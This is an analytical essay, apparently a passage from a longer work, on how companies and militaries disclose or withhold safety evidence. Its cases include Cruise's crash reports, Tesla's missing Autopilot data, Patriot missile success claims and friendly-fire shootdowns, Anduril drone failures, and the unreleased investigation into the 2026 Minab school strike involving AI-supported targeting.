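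Luu, an engineer who wrote a commentary on the report, argued that the conduct criticized there is normal in technology companies. If so, Cruise may stand out mainly because lawyers read its messages. NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 slightly supports this. Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and found four more that needed extra detail, all about low-speed crashes with no severe injuries. Cruise may have left out that detail because it habitually wrote thin reports, which fits the evidence as well as habitual concealment does.

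### Whether the silence cost more than the crash

The penalties for incomplete reporting were small:

- $112,500 to the CPUC, the maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024)
- $1.5 million to NHTSA
- $500,000 in the criminal case

These add up to about $2.1 million. SFist (2024) reports that Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million, and that the CPUC declined to investigate independently and relied on the report Cruise had paid for.

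Cruise's larger loss was its permission to operate. On October 24, 2023, the DMV suspended its driverless permits despite two days of pleading calls from its executives. Cruise then stopped driverless service everywhere, recalled the software in 950 vehicles and lost much of its senior leadership. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business after putting more than $10 billion into it since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024).

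The cover-up does not fully explain the end of Cruise. One of the DMV's two grounds for the suspension was that the cars could not respond safely to an incident involving a pedestrian, and it could have suspended Cruise on that ground even if the company had been candid. GM (2024) attributed its withdrawal to the time and money needed to expand and to growing competition, and didn't mention the crash. GM had reasons to prefer that explanation, but Cruise was losing money, and GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year by restructuring it.

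Still, Cruise probably did itself more harm by staying silent about the dragging than it would have by disclosing it on the first morning. Another driver had caused the initial collision, and Cruise soon had a software change that would have kept its car stationary. It could have reported a serious fault with a repair under way, but after its silence it had to persuade regulators to believe what it said about the repair.

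The fines alone would not have deterred a company worried about the next day's headlines. The real threat was the DMV's power to take cars off the road by withdrawing the company's operating permit. California issues no comparable permit to developers of general AI models. Under the relaxed federal order, Cruise would have had until October 7 to file its first report. The extra time might have let the paralegal learn the facts, but NHTSA would also have waited longer for information if Cruise had sent no video.

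### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo suffered severe injuries (Insurance Journal, 2026).

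The plaintiffs' lawyers wanted the detailed recording of the car's last seconds, but Tesla said it did not have it. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the plaintiffs then hired a specialist, known online as greentheonly, who recovered the data from a chip in the wrecked car. The data indicated that the car had sent its recording to Tesla shortly after the crash, and Tesla later acknowledged that the recording had been on its servers. One of its lawyers told the newspaper that the company's handling of the data had been "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. He said Tesla hadn't thought it had the file and was glad to find it because it was helpful.

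A large company can lose track of one file among millions. The recording also helped Tesla in one respect, and Tesla had less reason to hide it if it supported the company's defence that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. But the plaintiffs also used the data to show what Autopilot had detected and failed to do, and Tesla could call the file helpful only after it was in evidence.

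Tesla's search records would be the best test of its explanation. They could support it by showing that staff searched in the wrong place in good faith, or refute it by showing that someone found the file and kept quiet, but the public has no such evidence. Cruise's motives are therefore much better documented than Tesla's, even though Tesla's failure lasted years and Cruise's lasted weeks.

Courts are slower than the buyers in Milgrom's theory to assume that missing evidence is unfavourable. Under the US federal rules, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable only after finding that a party meant to deprive its opponent of it, and not if the party was merely careless. Plaintiffs who can't afford a specialist, or whose car has been scrapped, may therefore gain little from the fact that the manufacturer should have had the data.

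In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement.

The punitive award penalized more than the withholding of data. The trial also dealt with Tesla's marketing, and the plaintiffs' lead lawyer told jurors that the name Autopilot itself showed a willingness to mislead, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. Nobody outside the jury room knows how much the missing file contributed to the award.

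A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argued that Tesla had done nothing reprehensible enough to justify punishment. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the $42.6 million in compensation, or about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief for Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

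### Tesla's redactions and Waymo's data

Tesla has also kept much of its routine crash reporting from the public. In the files NHTSA published in 2025, Tesla's entries generally had a confidentiality notice in place of the narrative. Readers could see roughly where and when a crash had happened, but not what the car had done. When The Washington Post sued for fuller records, Tesla told the court that competitors could use them to judge how well each version of its technology worked.

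That is a plausible reason to withhold a software version, but a weaker one to withhold the whole account of a crash, because Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, competes with Tesla and lets the public read its narratives. Tesla does have more to fear from lawsuits, because it has sold millions of cars with driver assistance and courts often ask about their drivers first. Tesla may be withholding the narratives because of that exposure, a poor record, or both. Outsiders at least know that the reports exist, so they have more reason to be suspicious of Tesla than they had to be of Google in August 2026.

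Waymo publishes more than the order requires. Its files list its crashes, with the ID numbers of its NHTSA reports, and the miles its cars have driven in each city. In November 2026, Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* reported that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

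Waymo has an interest in looking safe too, because it wants permission to operate in more cities, and a company with a good record loses little by publishing it. It also chooses which human drivers to compare its cars with, and its crash counts leave out near misses. But other people can check its crash list against NHTSA's records, recalculate the rates and try a different comparison. If Waymo had overstated the human crash rate by a quarter, its cars would still have had about 78% fewer injury crashes. The advantage would disappear only if the human rate were more than five times too high.

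The mileage is harder to check because it comes from the company, although California collects some of its own figures. Tesla also publishes crash rates for cars using Autopilot, but drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and outsiders lack the data to correct for that. NHTSA says companies have sometimes put their systems in the wrong category, so even a simple count of reports can be misleading.

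## Patriot, Anduril and the money that depends on weapon tests

A road-safety regulator gains nothing when a car looks safer than it is, but the buyer of a weapon may gain from a flattering test result. An armed service usually puts each major weapon under a programme office, which manages its purchase and upgrades. The office's budget, and to some extent its staff's careers, depend on the weapon's success, and the contractor wants the next order. If the office and the contractor judge the weapon together, none of the evaluators benefits from a bad result.

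Bad news can also bring in money, so a service that wants a replacement has reason to stress the old weapon's faults and the strength of foreign ones. Often the most useful message for a budget is that the weapon works, but the threat is growing and more money would make the weapon better. US officials made roughly this case for the Patriot air-defence missile during the 1991 Gulf War, in statements that Hildreth (1992), a Congressional Research Service analyst, collected in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*. The Army secretary told Congress that the Patriot was a great success and that the Army could improve it. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney cited Iraq's nightly missile attacks when he asked for money for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a much larger missile-defence programme.

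### The falling success rate of 1991

Raytheon built the Patriot to shoot down aircraft, and the Army later adapted it to stop short-range missiles. Iraq fired about 80 modified Scud missiles that came down in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia. The Patriot engaged about 44 of them, which means that crews fired at least one interceptor at each. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, trace how the Army lowered its overall success rate after the war. With Hildreth's collection and Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*, the sequence runs as follows:

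| Date | Official claim |
|---|---|
| January 31, 1991 | 33 of 33 engaged Scuds hit |
| February 15, 1991 | 41 of 42 intercepted (President George H. W. Bush, at Raytheon's factory) |
| March 1991 | 45 of 47 intercepted, or 96% |
| May 1991 | 69% overall |
| December 1991 | Over 80% in Saudi Arabia, over 50% in Israel |
| April 1992 | 70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel, 59% overall |

The 59% refers to 26 of 44 engagements. In 22 of the 26, the Army believed that a Patriot had destroyed or disabled the warhead. In the other four, it believed that the Patriot had pushed the Scud off course or weakened its explosion. The Army was highly confident that the warhead had been destroyed in only about 11 engagements, a quarter of the 44.

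The wartime claims may have been honest. The Patriot's computer displayed a "probable kill" when an interceptor exploded near the target's predicted position. But the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance at which the interceptor was likely to destroy a warhead. The Scuds also broke up as they fell, and crews fired at least 45% of their 158 interceptors at debris or false targets. People on the ground and television viewers saw an explosion in the sky. The House Committee on Government Operations thought many of the people who repeated the claims, including Bush, probably didn't know they were false (*Performance of the Patriot Missile System*, 1992).

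After the war the Army had time to check, so its incentives matter more. According to the committee, nine officials from the Patriot programme office and related Army offices did the assessment with Raytheon's staff, and the Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 for its analysis. They relied on two main documents. One was a spreadsheet that an Army office compiled from telephone calls. Its supporting notes included cases in which crews reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. The other was one engineer's damage survey. He spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia, covered about a third of the engagements there, and often reached a site after others had filled in the crater. If he reported no damage, the Army took that as evidence that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead, although some warheads could have landed unseen in the desert.

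Hildreth thought one could argue that the Army resolved gaps and contradictions in favour of a kill. A team with an interest in success could do this without lying. But he also found one engagement that the Army scored as a failure even though its own method seemed to allow a success, so the team did not claim every success it could. Good data were also scarce. The Army hadn't routinely attached recorders to the Patriot's controls, apparently because it feared they would cause malfunctions.

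On February 25, 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), traced the failure to a software error that grew the longer the system ran. The battery had been running for over 100 hours, so it looked for the Scud in the wrong place. Two weeks before the attack, Israel had given the Army data that showed some loss of accuracy. Sixteen days after the attack, an Army general told a House committee that, as far as the Army could tell, "about the only problem with the Patriot was the generator". The Army was still investigating Dhahran, and the Pentagon told Congress about the software problem in July.

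### What GAO and Postol found

GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992) reviewed the engagements in which the Army had high confidence. GAO found strong evidence that a warhead was destroyed in about 9% of all engagements, or roughly four Scuds. Strong evidence meant findings such as Patriot fragments in a recovered Scud, or radar data showing debris and a sudden slowing after the explosion. For another 16%, the Army had weaker evidence, such as radar data showing only that a Patriot had come close.

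The 9% measures how many kills the Army could support with strong evidence, though people sometimes quote it as the Patriot's success rate. The true success rate could have been higher, because some kills may have left no evidence, or lower, because even strong evidence can mislead. GAO concluded that nobody had the data to say how well the Patriot had worked.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the Patriot had hardly worked. He first noted that damage in Israel was somewhat greater after the Patriots arrived than before. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it didn't fit a success rate of 96%. He and his colleague George Lewis then examined television footage of the engagements.

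A falling Scud moved about 70 metres between two frames of video, while a Patriot had to explode within about 5 to 10 metres to destroy the warhead. The footage therefore couldn't confirm a hit, but it could reveal a large miss. Let d be the distance the Scud appears to move between frames. In the first frame that shows the explosion, let N be the distance from the Scud to the centre of the explosion, measured in units of d. The Patriot may have exploded up to one frame earlier, so it missed by at least

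d × (N − 1)

Postol and Lewis called an attempt a clear miss only if N was 3 or more, which means a miss of at least 140 metres when d is 70 metres. The chance that a fragment hits falls with the square of the distance, so a warhead 140 metres away is about 200 times less likely to be damaged than one 10 metres away. They also looked for a flash on the ground, which indicated that the warhead had survived and exploded.

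They scored 27 to 29 engagements and found 26 to 28 failures and no destroyed warheads. The Army's 59% success rate would mean only 18 failures in all 44 engagements. The two counts can't both be right, even if the Patriot succeeded in every engagement that wasn't caught on camera.

Postol had a stake in the argument too. Much of his first article criticized people who used the Patriot's apparent success to promote the Strategic Defense Initiative. But he worked from public footage, so his opponents could check his work. Raytheon and others objected that the cameras were too slow and recorded only two dimensions, and GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) concluded that the tapes were not reliable enough to count hits and misses. However, GAO had not done a technical review of the videos and relied on experts, some of whom worked for the Army or for companies that produced and tested the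 Patriot.

Sullivan and five other physicists later examined the objections and rejected most of them, because measuring a miss of hundreds of metres doesn't require precision to within ten metres. One of the six doubted that Postol and Lewis were right that the bright object was the warhead, though he supported the overall conclusions. *Response to Science & Global Security Article* objects that Postol and Lewis chose criteria that "virtually guarantee" failure.

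Israel's wartime defence minister and military chief of staff both said the Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over their country. Israel was developing its own interceptor, the Arrow, so it may have had a reason to belittle an American one. But the Israelis had also collected damage data faster and more systematically than the Americans in Saudi Arabia. The Patriot's success rate is still uncertain, but based on the evidence it was well below the Army's figure of 59%.

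In 1994 the American Physical Society offered to compare the footage with the Army's secret data, but the Pentagon declined, saying another review would add little. Its classified scores for individual Scuds could have shown exactly where the two analyses disagreed. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that manufacturers and the Pentagon had also made many overstated, misleading or unverifiable claims about other Gulf War weapons, including the F-117 stealth aircraft and the Tomahawk cruise missile.

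### The allied aircraft shot down in 2003

By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army had improved the Patriot considerably. It worked well against Iraqi missiles, which were slower than the old Scuds and didn't break up in flight. But on March 23, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

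The Patriot's computer had classified both aircraft as enemy missiles. It identified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Soldiers still decided whether to fire, but they had about a minute and depended heavily on what the computer showed them. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, called the operating procedure "largely automatic" and wrote that crews had learned to trust the software.

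On May 14, 2004, the British defence minister Caplin (2004) announced the findings of the Royal Air Force's inquiry into the Tornado. The summary, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), lists eight contributory factors, five of them about the Patriot:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq had.
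- The rules for firing in self-defence did too little to protect friendly aircraft.
- Crews had trained to fire early. If this one had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.
- The battery was operating largely alone, because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States.
- The battery had not loaded one of the two sets of codes it could have used to recognise friendly aircraft.

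The other three included a fault in the Tornado's transponder, which should have identified the aircraft as friendly. The inquiry also found that certain power failures in the transponder might not trigger a cockpit warning, and that British instructions on flying without a transponder were misleading. The Royal Air Force had an obvious interest in blaming the Patriot, so its admissions about its own aircraft and instructions make the rest of the list more credible.

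US Central Command, which ran the war, released its findings the same day. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports its conclusions that the transponder's failure caused the misidentification and that the crew followed existing procedures and rules. The British inquiry agreed on both points but also faulted the procedures and rules themselves, which matters more for the safety of later pilots flying near Patriot batteries. The two countries had shared their evidence, so the difference is unlikely to come from what each knew.

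The US took over 20 months to release an account of White's death. Central Command published a summary on a Friday evening in December 2004. A spokeswoman told Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, that the timing allowed officials to notify the family first, and that the long delay came from a review the commander had requested, though she didn't know its outcome. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the summary did not explain why the batteries had mistaken the aircraft for a missile. It disclosed that soldiers had broken standard procedures when they launched, but gave no details.

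Some of the explanation had been available within the Army for over a year. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing from the summer of 2003 on poor communication with aircraft and on crews who had focused on missiles for so long that some of their other skills had "atrophied". In *Blue On Blue*, a local television investigation from February 2004, Riggs asked whether chronic faults in the Patriot had contributed to White's death. Until then, the Army had uniformly praised the system's performance.

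*Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (U.S. Army, 2004) presented the Army's own findings, apparently on the same day as the summary of White's case. It led with nine intercepts out of nine. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and a probable ninth. Neither count includes the two friendly aircraft that Patriot crews fired on. If those aircraft and the nine missiles were the only targets, 18% of the targets were friendly.

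The Defense Science Board explained that even a low error rate was dangerous because the Patriot had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, over 4,000 for every Iraqi missile that the Patriot engaged. The board also criticised the encrypted system for identifying friendly aircraft, which had already performed badly in many training exercises, and wrote that it was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed the problem. The board published 21 pages, mostly appendices, and the full report is classified.

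Some members of the board's task force had defended the Patriot before. David Heebner had accompanied the Army's witness to the House hearing in 1992, and George Schneiter had signed the Pentagon's refusal of a further review in 1994. They still joined in a report that called for giving crews more control over the machine. *Patriot Wars* (2017), from the Washington think tank CNAS, later used the Patriot's history as a lesson for newer autonomous weapons.

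The US armed forces can release more when they choose to. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, December 2025) announced that the Navy had published investigations into four incidents. In one, a Navy cruiser had shot down an American F/A-18 about a year earlier.

### Anduril's failed tests in 2025

Anduril, an American company founded in 2017, makes drones and the software that controls them. It says it is faster than older contractors because it develops products largely with its own money and then sells them, instead of waiting for the government to pay for development. This gives it a strong reason to fix faults, but also to make a product look ready. In June 2025 investors valued the company at $30.5 billion, a price that depended mostly on future orders.

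The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats using Anduril's software had rejected commands and idled during a Navy exercise off California in May, and crews had to tow them back. Sailors later warned in writing that people could die if the Navy didn't correct the problems, and that the contractor had misled the Navy.

Reuters reported the same month that two of Anduril's Altius drones had crashed during Air Force tests in Florida. The Journal also described complaints from Ukraine, where the security service had stopped using the Altius in 2024 after drones crashed or missed their targets.

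Anduril replied that it tests constantly, that frequent failure is a normal part of developing weapons, and that these cases didn't reveal a basic flaw in its technology. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but some of its critics had interests too. Rivals may leak an embarrassing document, and Ukraine has its own drone makers, which compete with Anduril. The sailors are harder to dismiss because they wrote for their superiors, not for the press, and would have been near the boats if anything went wrong. They could still have misunderstood the software, or mistaken a salesman's optimism for deceit.

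The Pentagon, the buyer, had publicly promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous weapons by August 2025. Officials who wanted to meet that deadline therefore also had a reason to play down the sailors' warning, though no public record shows that they did.

The Patriot's history gives Anduril's reply some support. According to the Army, the improved Patriot passed every engineering test against missiles before the Gulf War. During the war, the Scuds broke up in flight, which the tests evidently hadn't prepared the system for. So a company that never reports a failed test may be testing too gently.

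But an unsafe product also fails often, so the number of failures alone can't tell an outsider which explanation is right. Other evidence could:

| Evidence | Healthy development | Unsafe product |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Falls from one version to the next | Stays high after supposed repairs |
| Cause | Usually new, and engineers can explain it | The same fault returns |
| Setting | A prototype on a test range with nobody at risk | A product already sold, or a test close to people |
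| Warnings | The company listed known faults beforehand | Users discovered them during the exercise |
| Response | Testing stops until someone corrects a dangerous fault | The schedule continues regardless |

On this evidence, the Altius crashes in Florida are the least worrying, because they happened on a test range. The complaints from Ukraine are more worrying because they concern a product in use, though Russian jamming makes combat there unusually hard for any drone. The boat failures fall in between. Idling is a sensible default for a machine that has lost its instructions, unless it leaves a boat adrift in other vessels' way. It would help most to know what Anduril told the Navy before the exercise, because the accusation that it misled the sailors concerns its honesty as well as its engineering.

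Anduril could also publish the number of trials. Two crashes in 500 flights would support its account much better than two in ten. A few clean flights after a repair would prove little, because a drone that crashes on average once in ten flights has a 35% chance of completing ten without a crash and a 4% chance of completing thirty. The flights would also need to resemble combat, because Ukrainian soldiers could learn very little from a low failure rate in clear weather without jamming.

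### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 because it didn't trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The services run most of the tests, but the office approves the test plans for major weapons, watches the tests and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. Its budget doesn't depend on whether a particular weapon succeeds.

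The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, can be blunt in its public reports. In its report on the Patriot for 2005, it disclosed that an interceptor had failed to hit its target and that the Army was still looking for the cause. It put the details of other Patriot tests in a classified report.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size, and to end its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and unnecessary work, and the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. CNN reported that the order came shortly after the office had decided to oversee testing of Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile-defence system. The timing suggests a link, but the administration was cutting staff across the government and might have reduced the office anyway.

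The office still had its legal duties in 2026, but the cuts left it fewer people to carry them out. A smaller staff can attend fewer tests and has less time to challenge a programme office's figures. Even before the cuts, starting with its report for 2021, the office had reserved some unclassified findings for an edition that the public couldn't read.

When a public report lists no failures for a weapon, readers can't easily tell whether the weapon worked, the office withheld the findings, or nobody independent examined the tests. As in Dye's model, a programme office with bad results could benefit from that doubt.

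Even at full strength, the office could not guarantee that the military's claims about its weapons were accurate. It had existed for eight years when the Army announced that the Patriot had hit 33 out of 33 Scuds, yet Congress's own analysts and outside physicists did most of the work of publicly correcting that claim. The office also concentrates on major programmes, so it may never review a small purchase of drones or boats. For those weapons, outsiders may have to rely on sailors putting their warnings in writing and somebody passing them to a newspaper.

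## The Minab school strike and the use of classification

Most of what the public knows about the deadliest reported strike of the 2026 war on Iran also comes from officials talking to reporters. On February 28, the first day of the war, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American forces were using an AI-supported system to choose and plan targets that day. In April an investigating officer sent a report on the strike to US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East. By November 26 the Pentagon had not released any findings, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

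### The physical evidence and the death counts

The school building was once part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, the military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. Satellite images show that a wall separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016, according to *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026). An Iranian news agency released a video of a cruise missile hitting the base while smoke rose from the school. The investigative group Bellingcat identified the missile as a Tomahawk, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* notes that only the United States was using Tomahawks in this war.

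Iran had an obvious interest in blaming the United States, but American officials privately came to the same conclusion. President Trump, however, said in March that Iran had hit the school, and in June he said "I don't think it was us." In July he conceded that an American mistake was possible, but also suggested that images of American missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated". Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that Trump offered no evidence for that suggestion.

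Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the investigation was "complex" because the school stood on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Associated Press found that the school shared an outer compound with the base but had its own fence (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*). Cooper's description was therefore partly right, but it also made the strike easier to excuse.

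Nobody has published an official American death count, and the other figures differ:

| Source of the figure | Deaths | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars, a London group that tracks air strikes | 157 to 168 | Names for 157 people: 123 children and 34 adults |
| Iranian state media, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | 168 | No public list of names |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 182 | 168 children and 14 adults |
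| Iranian officials, in Stewart and Ali | More than 175 | Children and teachers |
| Bowman and colleagues | At least 165 | Civilians |
| O'Connor | 156 | Including 120 children |

Airwars' count is probably the most reliable because the group identified the victims one by one, although it worked from open sources and could not visit the site. The Iranian government's total of 168 is at the top of Airwars' range, even though the government controlled most of the news from Minab and had a reason to exaggerate, since it used the deaths for propaganda. The figure of 182 may come from someone mistaking the total for the number of children.

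### What unnamed officials said about the mistake

The video and satellite images can't explain why an American missile hit a school. Almost all of the explanation comes from officials who would not give their names:

- Central Command relied on long-outdated coordinates from another defence agency and mistook the school for part of the base, officials told The Intercept.
- An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, so commanders never saw the note. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* takes this from the Los Angeles Times.
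- The military's target-development platform displayed warnings that the intelligence was out of date, and senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency". Three sources told CNN this, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

The claim about outdated intelligence is well supported. It fits the satellite images, and several news organisations heard it from officials, though some may have spoken to the same people. An official also told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years ago, which matches the reported 2019 note.

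The claim about ignored warnings needs more caution, because fewer people made it and it accuses particular commanders. Somebody in the intelligence agencies might rather have readers blame commanders for ignoring good advice than analysts for failing to update a database. But both could have happened. The warnings apparently concerned the age of the data, so a commander could have dismissed them without knowing that anyone had ever identified the building as a school.

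The Decoder describes the database as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entries and whose replacement is years late. Congress's auditors publicly reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020, more than five years before the strike, so publishing a fault evidently doesn't guarantee that anyone repairs it.

### What part AI may have played

The main American targeting program is the Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that it combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, and lets staff plan a strike in minutes, which once took hours or days. It can suggest targets and rank ways of hitting them. At the time, it also used Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24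 hours, and The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly that many.

Claude did not necessarily suggest the school. Former officials told Albergotti that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, while the base in Minab would have been on a list that people had compiled over decades. Albergotti's sources also said that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, since an internet search could have found the school.

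Maven could still have contributed if it let planners work through an old list much faster, leaving people less time to notice an old error. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking only whether an AI mistook the school for a military site misses this possibility, because AI can amplify bad intelligence that it did not create.

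The public record leaves several questions open:

- Did planners select or approve this target in Maven?
- Did Claude summarise any document about the site, and was the summary accurate?
- Was Maven the platform that displayed the ignored warnings?
- Did anyone ask for an automated comparison of old and new satellite images, which the military can use when a reviewer notices something odd?
- How long did the last human reviewer spend on the target?

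Maven's logs might contain answers to some of these questions, but the military has not released any of the logs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command declined in March to say whether AI had played a role, citing the investigation.

### What Palantir and Anthropic said

Palantir was eager to take credit for the campaign. Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning* quotes its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, asking in March, "How do you do 2,000 strikes in 48 hours?" and crediting the technology together with the service members. Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) reports that he also called the war the first large combat operation really driven by AI.

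In September the German news site heise online (2026) reported that the United Nations considered the strike a war crime, that outdated target data were to blame, and that Bloomberg had traced a link to Palantir. Outlook India reported that month in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* that the company says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. That claim may be true, but it is easy to make while the government keeps the evidence. Palantir's responsibility also depends on which of its products Bloomberg's reporting concerned. The software would be partly at fault if it failed to pass on the analyst's note, but not if it displayed a warning that a commander ignored.

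The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A company whose model runs on a customer's secret networks may well not know. But a human decision doesn't rule out an AI failure, because a person can approve a bad target after reading a bad summary. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when the human is there to correct it. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's display had labelled as a fighter, killing 290 people.

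Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's military use became public days before the strike. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Proof that Claude had helped select a school as a target would have damaged Anthropic's reputation for caution, but it would also have supported the company's argument that its model was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. By October, Sankar was saying that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI, with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). His claim reassured Palantir's customer and presented Claude's role in the war, whatever it had been, as over.

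Fear of lawsuits probably explains little of what either company said. Crootof notes that military contractors are generally protected from product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of a defect. Contractors mainly want to win the next order.

### Who gains when AI takes the blame

Blaming AI would help any commander who overrode a warning, as well as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had reduced the Pentagon's efforts to prevent civilian casualties. An official told Bowman and colleagues that the cuts left Central Command with one staff member working on prevention. Wes Bryant, who used to work in the main office that Hegseth cut, told the Associated Press that the cuts had stopped it from updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other places that American forces must not hit. Bryant has a reason to defend the office, but his claim is specific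 and the Pentagon could refute it with its own records.

Clearing AI of blame also benefits some of the people involved. Hegseth had announced an "AI-first" strategy in January, so a finding against Maven would have embarrassed him as well as Palantir. Albergotti's account appeared less than three weeks after the strike and relied mostly on unnamed people. The one expert he quotes by name, Jack Shanahan, founded the Pentagon's Maven programme, though Shanahan also warned against relying too heavily on machines.

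Even the explanation that people made the mistake can help to sell software. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that better-connected systems and more AI would prevent such errors, and the Pentagon later announced a new programme for AI agents. By November, Palantir was promoting its work on civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). Its tools might be valuable, but Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features, and that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

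### Nine months of an unfinished investigation

The investigation's progress reached the public mainly through leaks and short official remarks:

- On March 5, Reuters reported that an initial inquiry had found American forces likely responsible.
- On March 11, The New York Times (2026) reported preliminary findings that a US Tomahawk had hit the school. The Pentagon had by then opened a formal investigation.
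- In April, a general from outside Central Command submitted the report.
- On May 19, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).
- On June 19, it was in its final stages, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).
- On July 13, more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified version within a week. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was "ongoing".
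- On October 15, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect publication before the midterm elections on November 3. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), from a small outlet hostile to the administration, relays this.

The report appears to have still been unpublished on December 5, after the elections. If the vote was a reason for waiting, either there were other reasons too, or Hegseth's advisers had made no promise about how soon after the vote the report would come out.

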